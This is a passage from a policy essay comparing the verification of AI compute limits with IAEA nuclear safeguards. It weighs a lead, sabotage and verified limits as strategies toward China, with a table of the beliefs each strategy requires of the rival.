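The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use. Its inspectors compare declared stocks with their own measurements and install seals and cameras. AI chips resemble nuclear material in that few places produce them and large projects are hard to run without them. But chips wear out or become outdated within years, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia.

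In other respects AI is harder to inspect. Inspectors can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, but they can't tell by looking at a chip which models it has trained. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Trained models can also be copied over the internet. Even nuclear inspectors have missed a great deal. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. It then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

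The nuclear bargain also let five countries keep their weapons, while an AI treaty would have to restrain the two leading countries. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up America's lead and might expose secrets. The plan relies first on sanctions against violators and, if those fail, on disrupting their AI projects. A treaty would therefore need some of the same means of sabotage as MAIM, though it would give states a clearer rule for when to use them.

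### What the rival would have to believe

Each strategy works only if the rival holds certain beliefs.

| Strategy | What the rival must believe | What it may do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A large lead | It can't catch up, and the leader won't use its advantage to destroy it | Race harder, steal models or attack early |
| Sabotage | Others would notice its project and disable it, but will leave it alone if it holds back | Build in secret, or strengthen its defences |
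| Verified limits | Superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, and the other side is complying | Refuse to sign, or sign and cheat |

A lead is safe if the rival believes that competing is not worthwhile and that it can rely on the leader's goodwill. These beliefs are hard to create together, because a stronger leader can discourage competition more convincingly, but its rival can rely less on its goodwill. Verified limits require more agreement about the danger than a lead does, but less trust, since each side can check some of what the other does.

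There is little evidence about what China's leaders believe. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected to the United States created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. If Beijing sees AI mainly as a tool for its economy, an American lead may frighten it less than Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but it would also have little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is part of the evidence Beijing has for judging American intentions.

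In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a call for the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. American and Chinese engineers could try to defeat each other's on-chip checks before either government decides whether to accept a limit.
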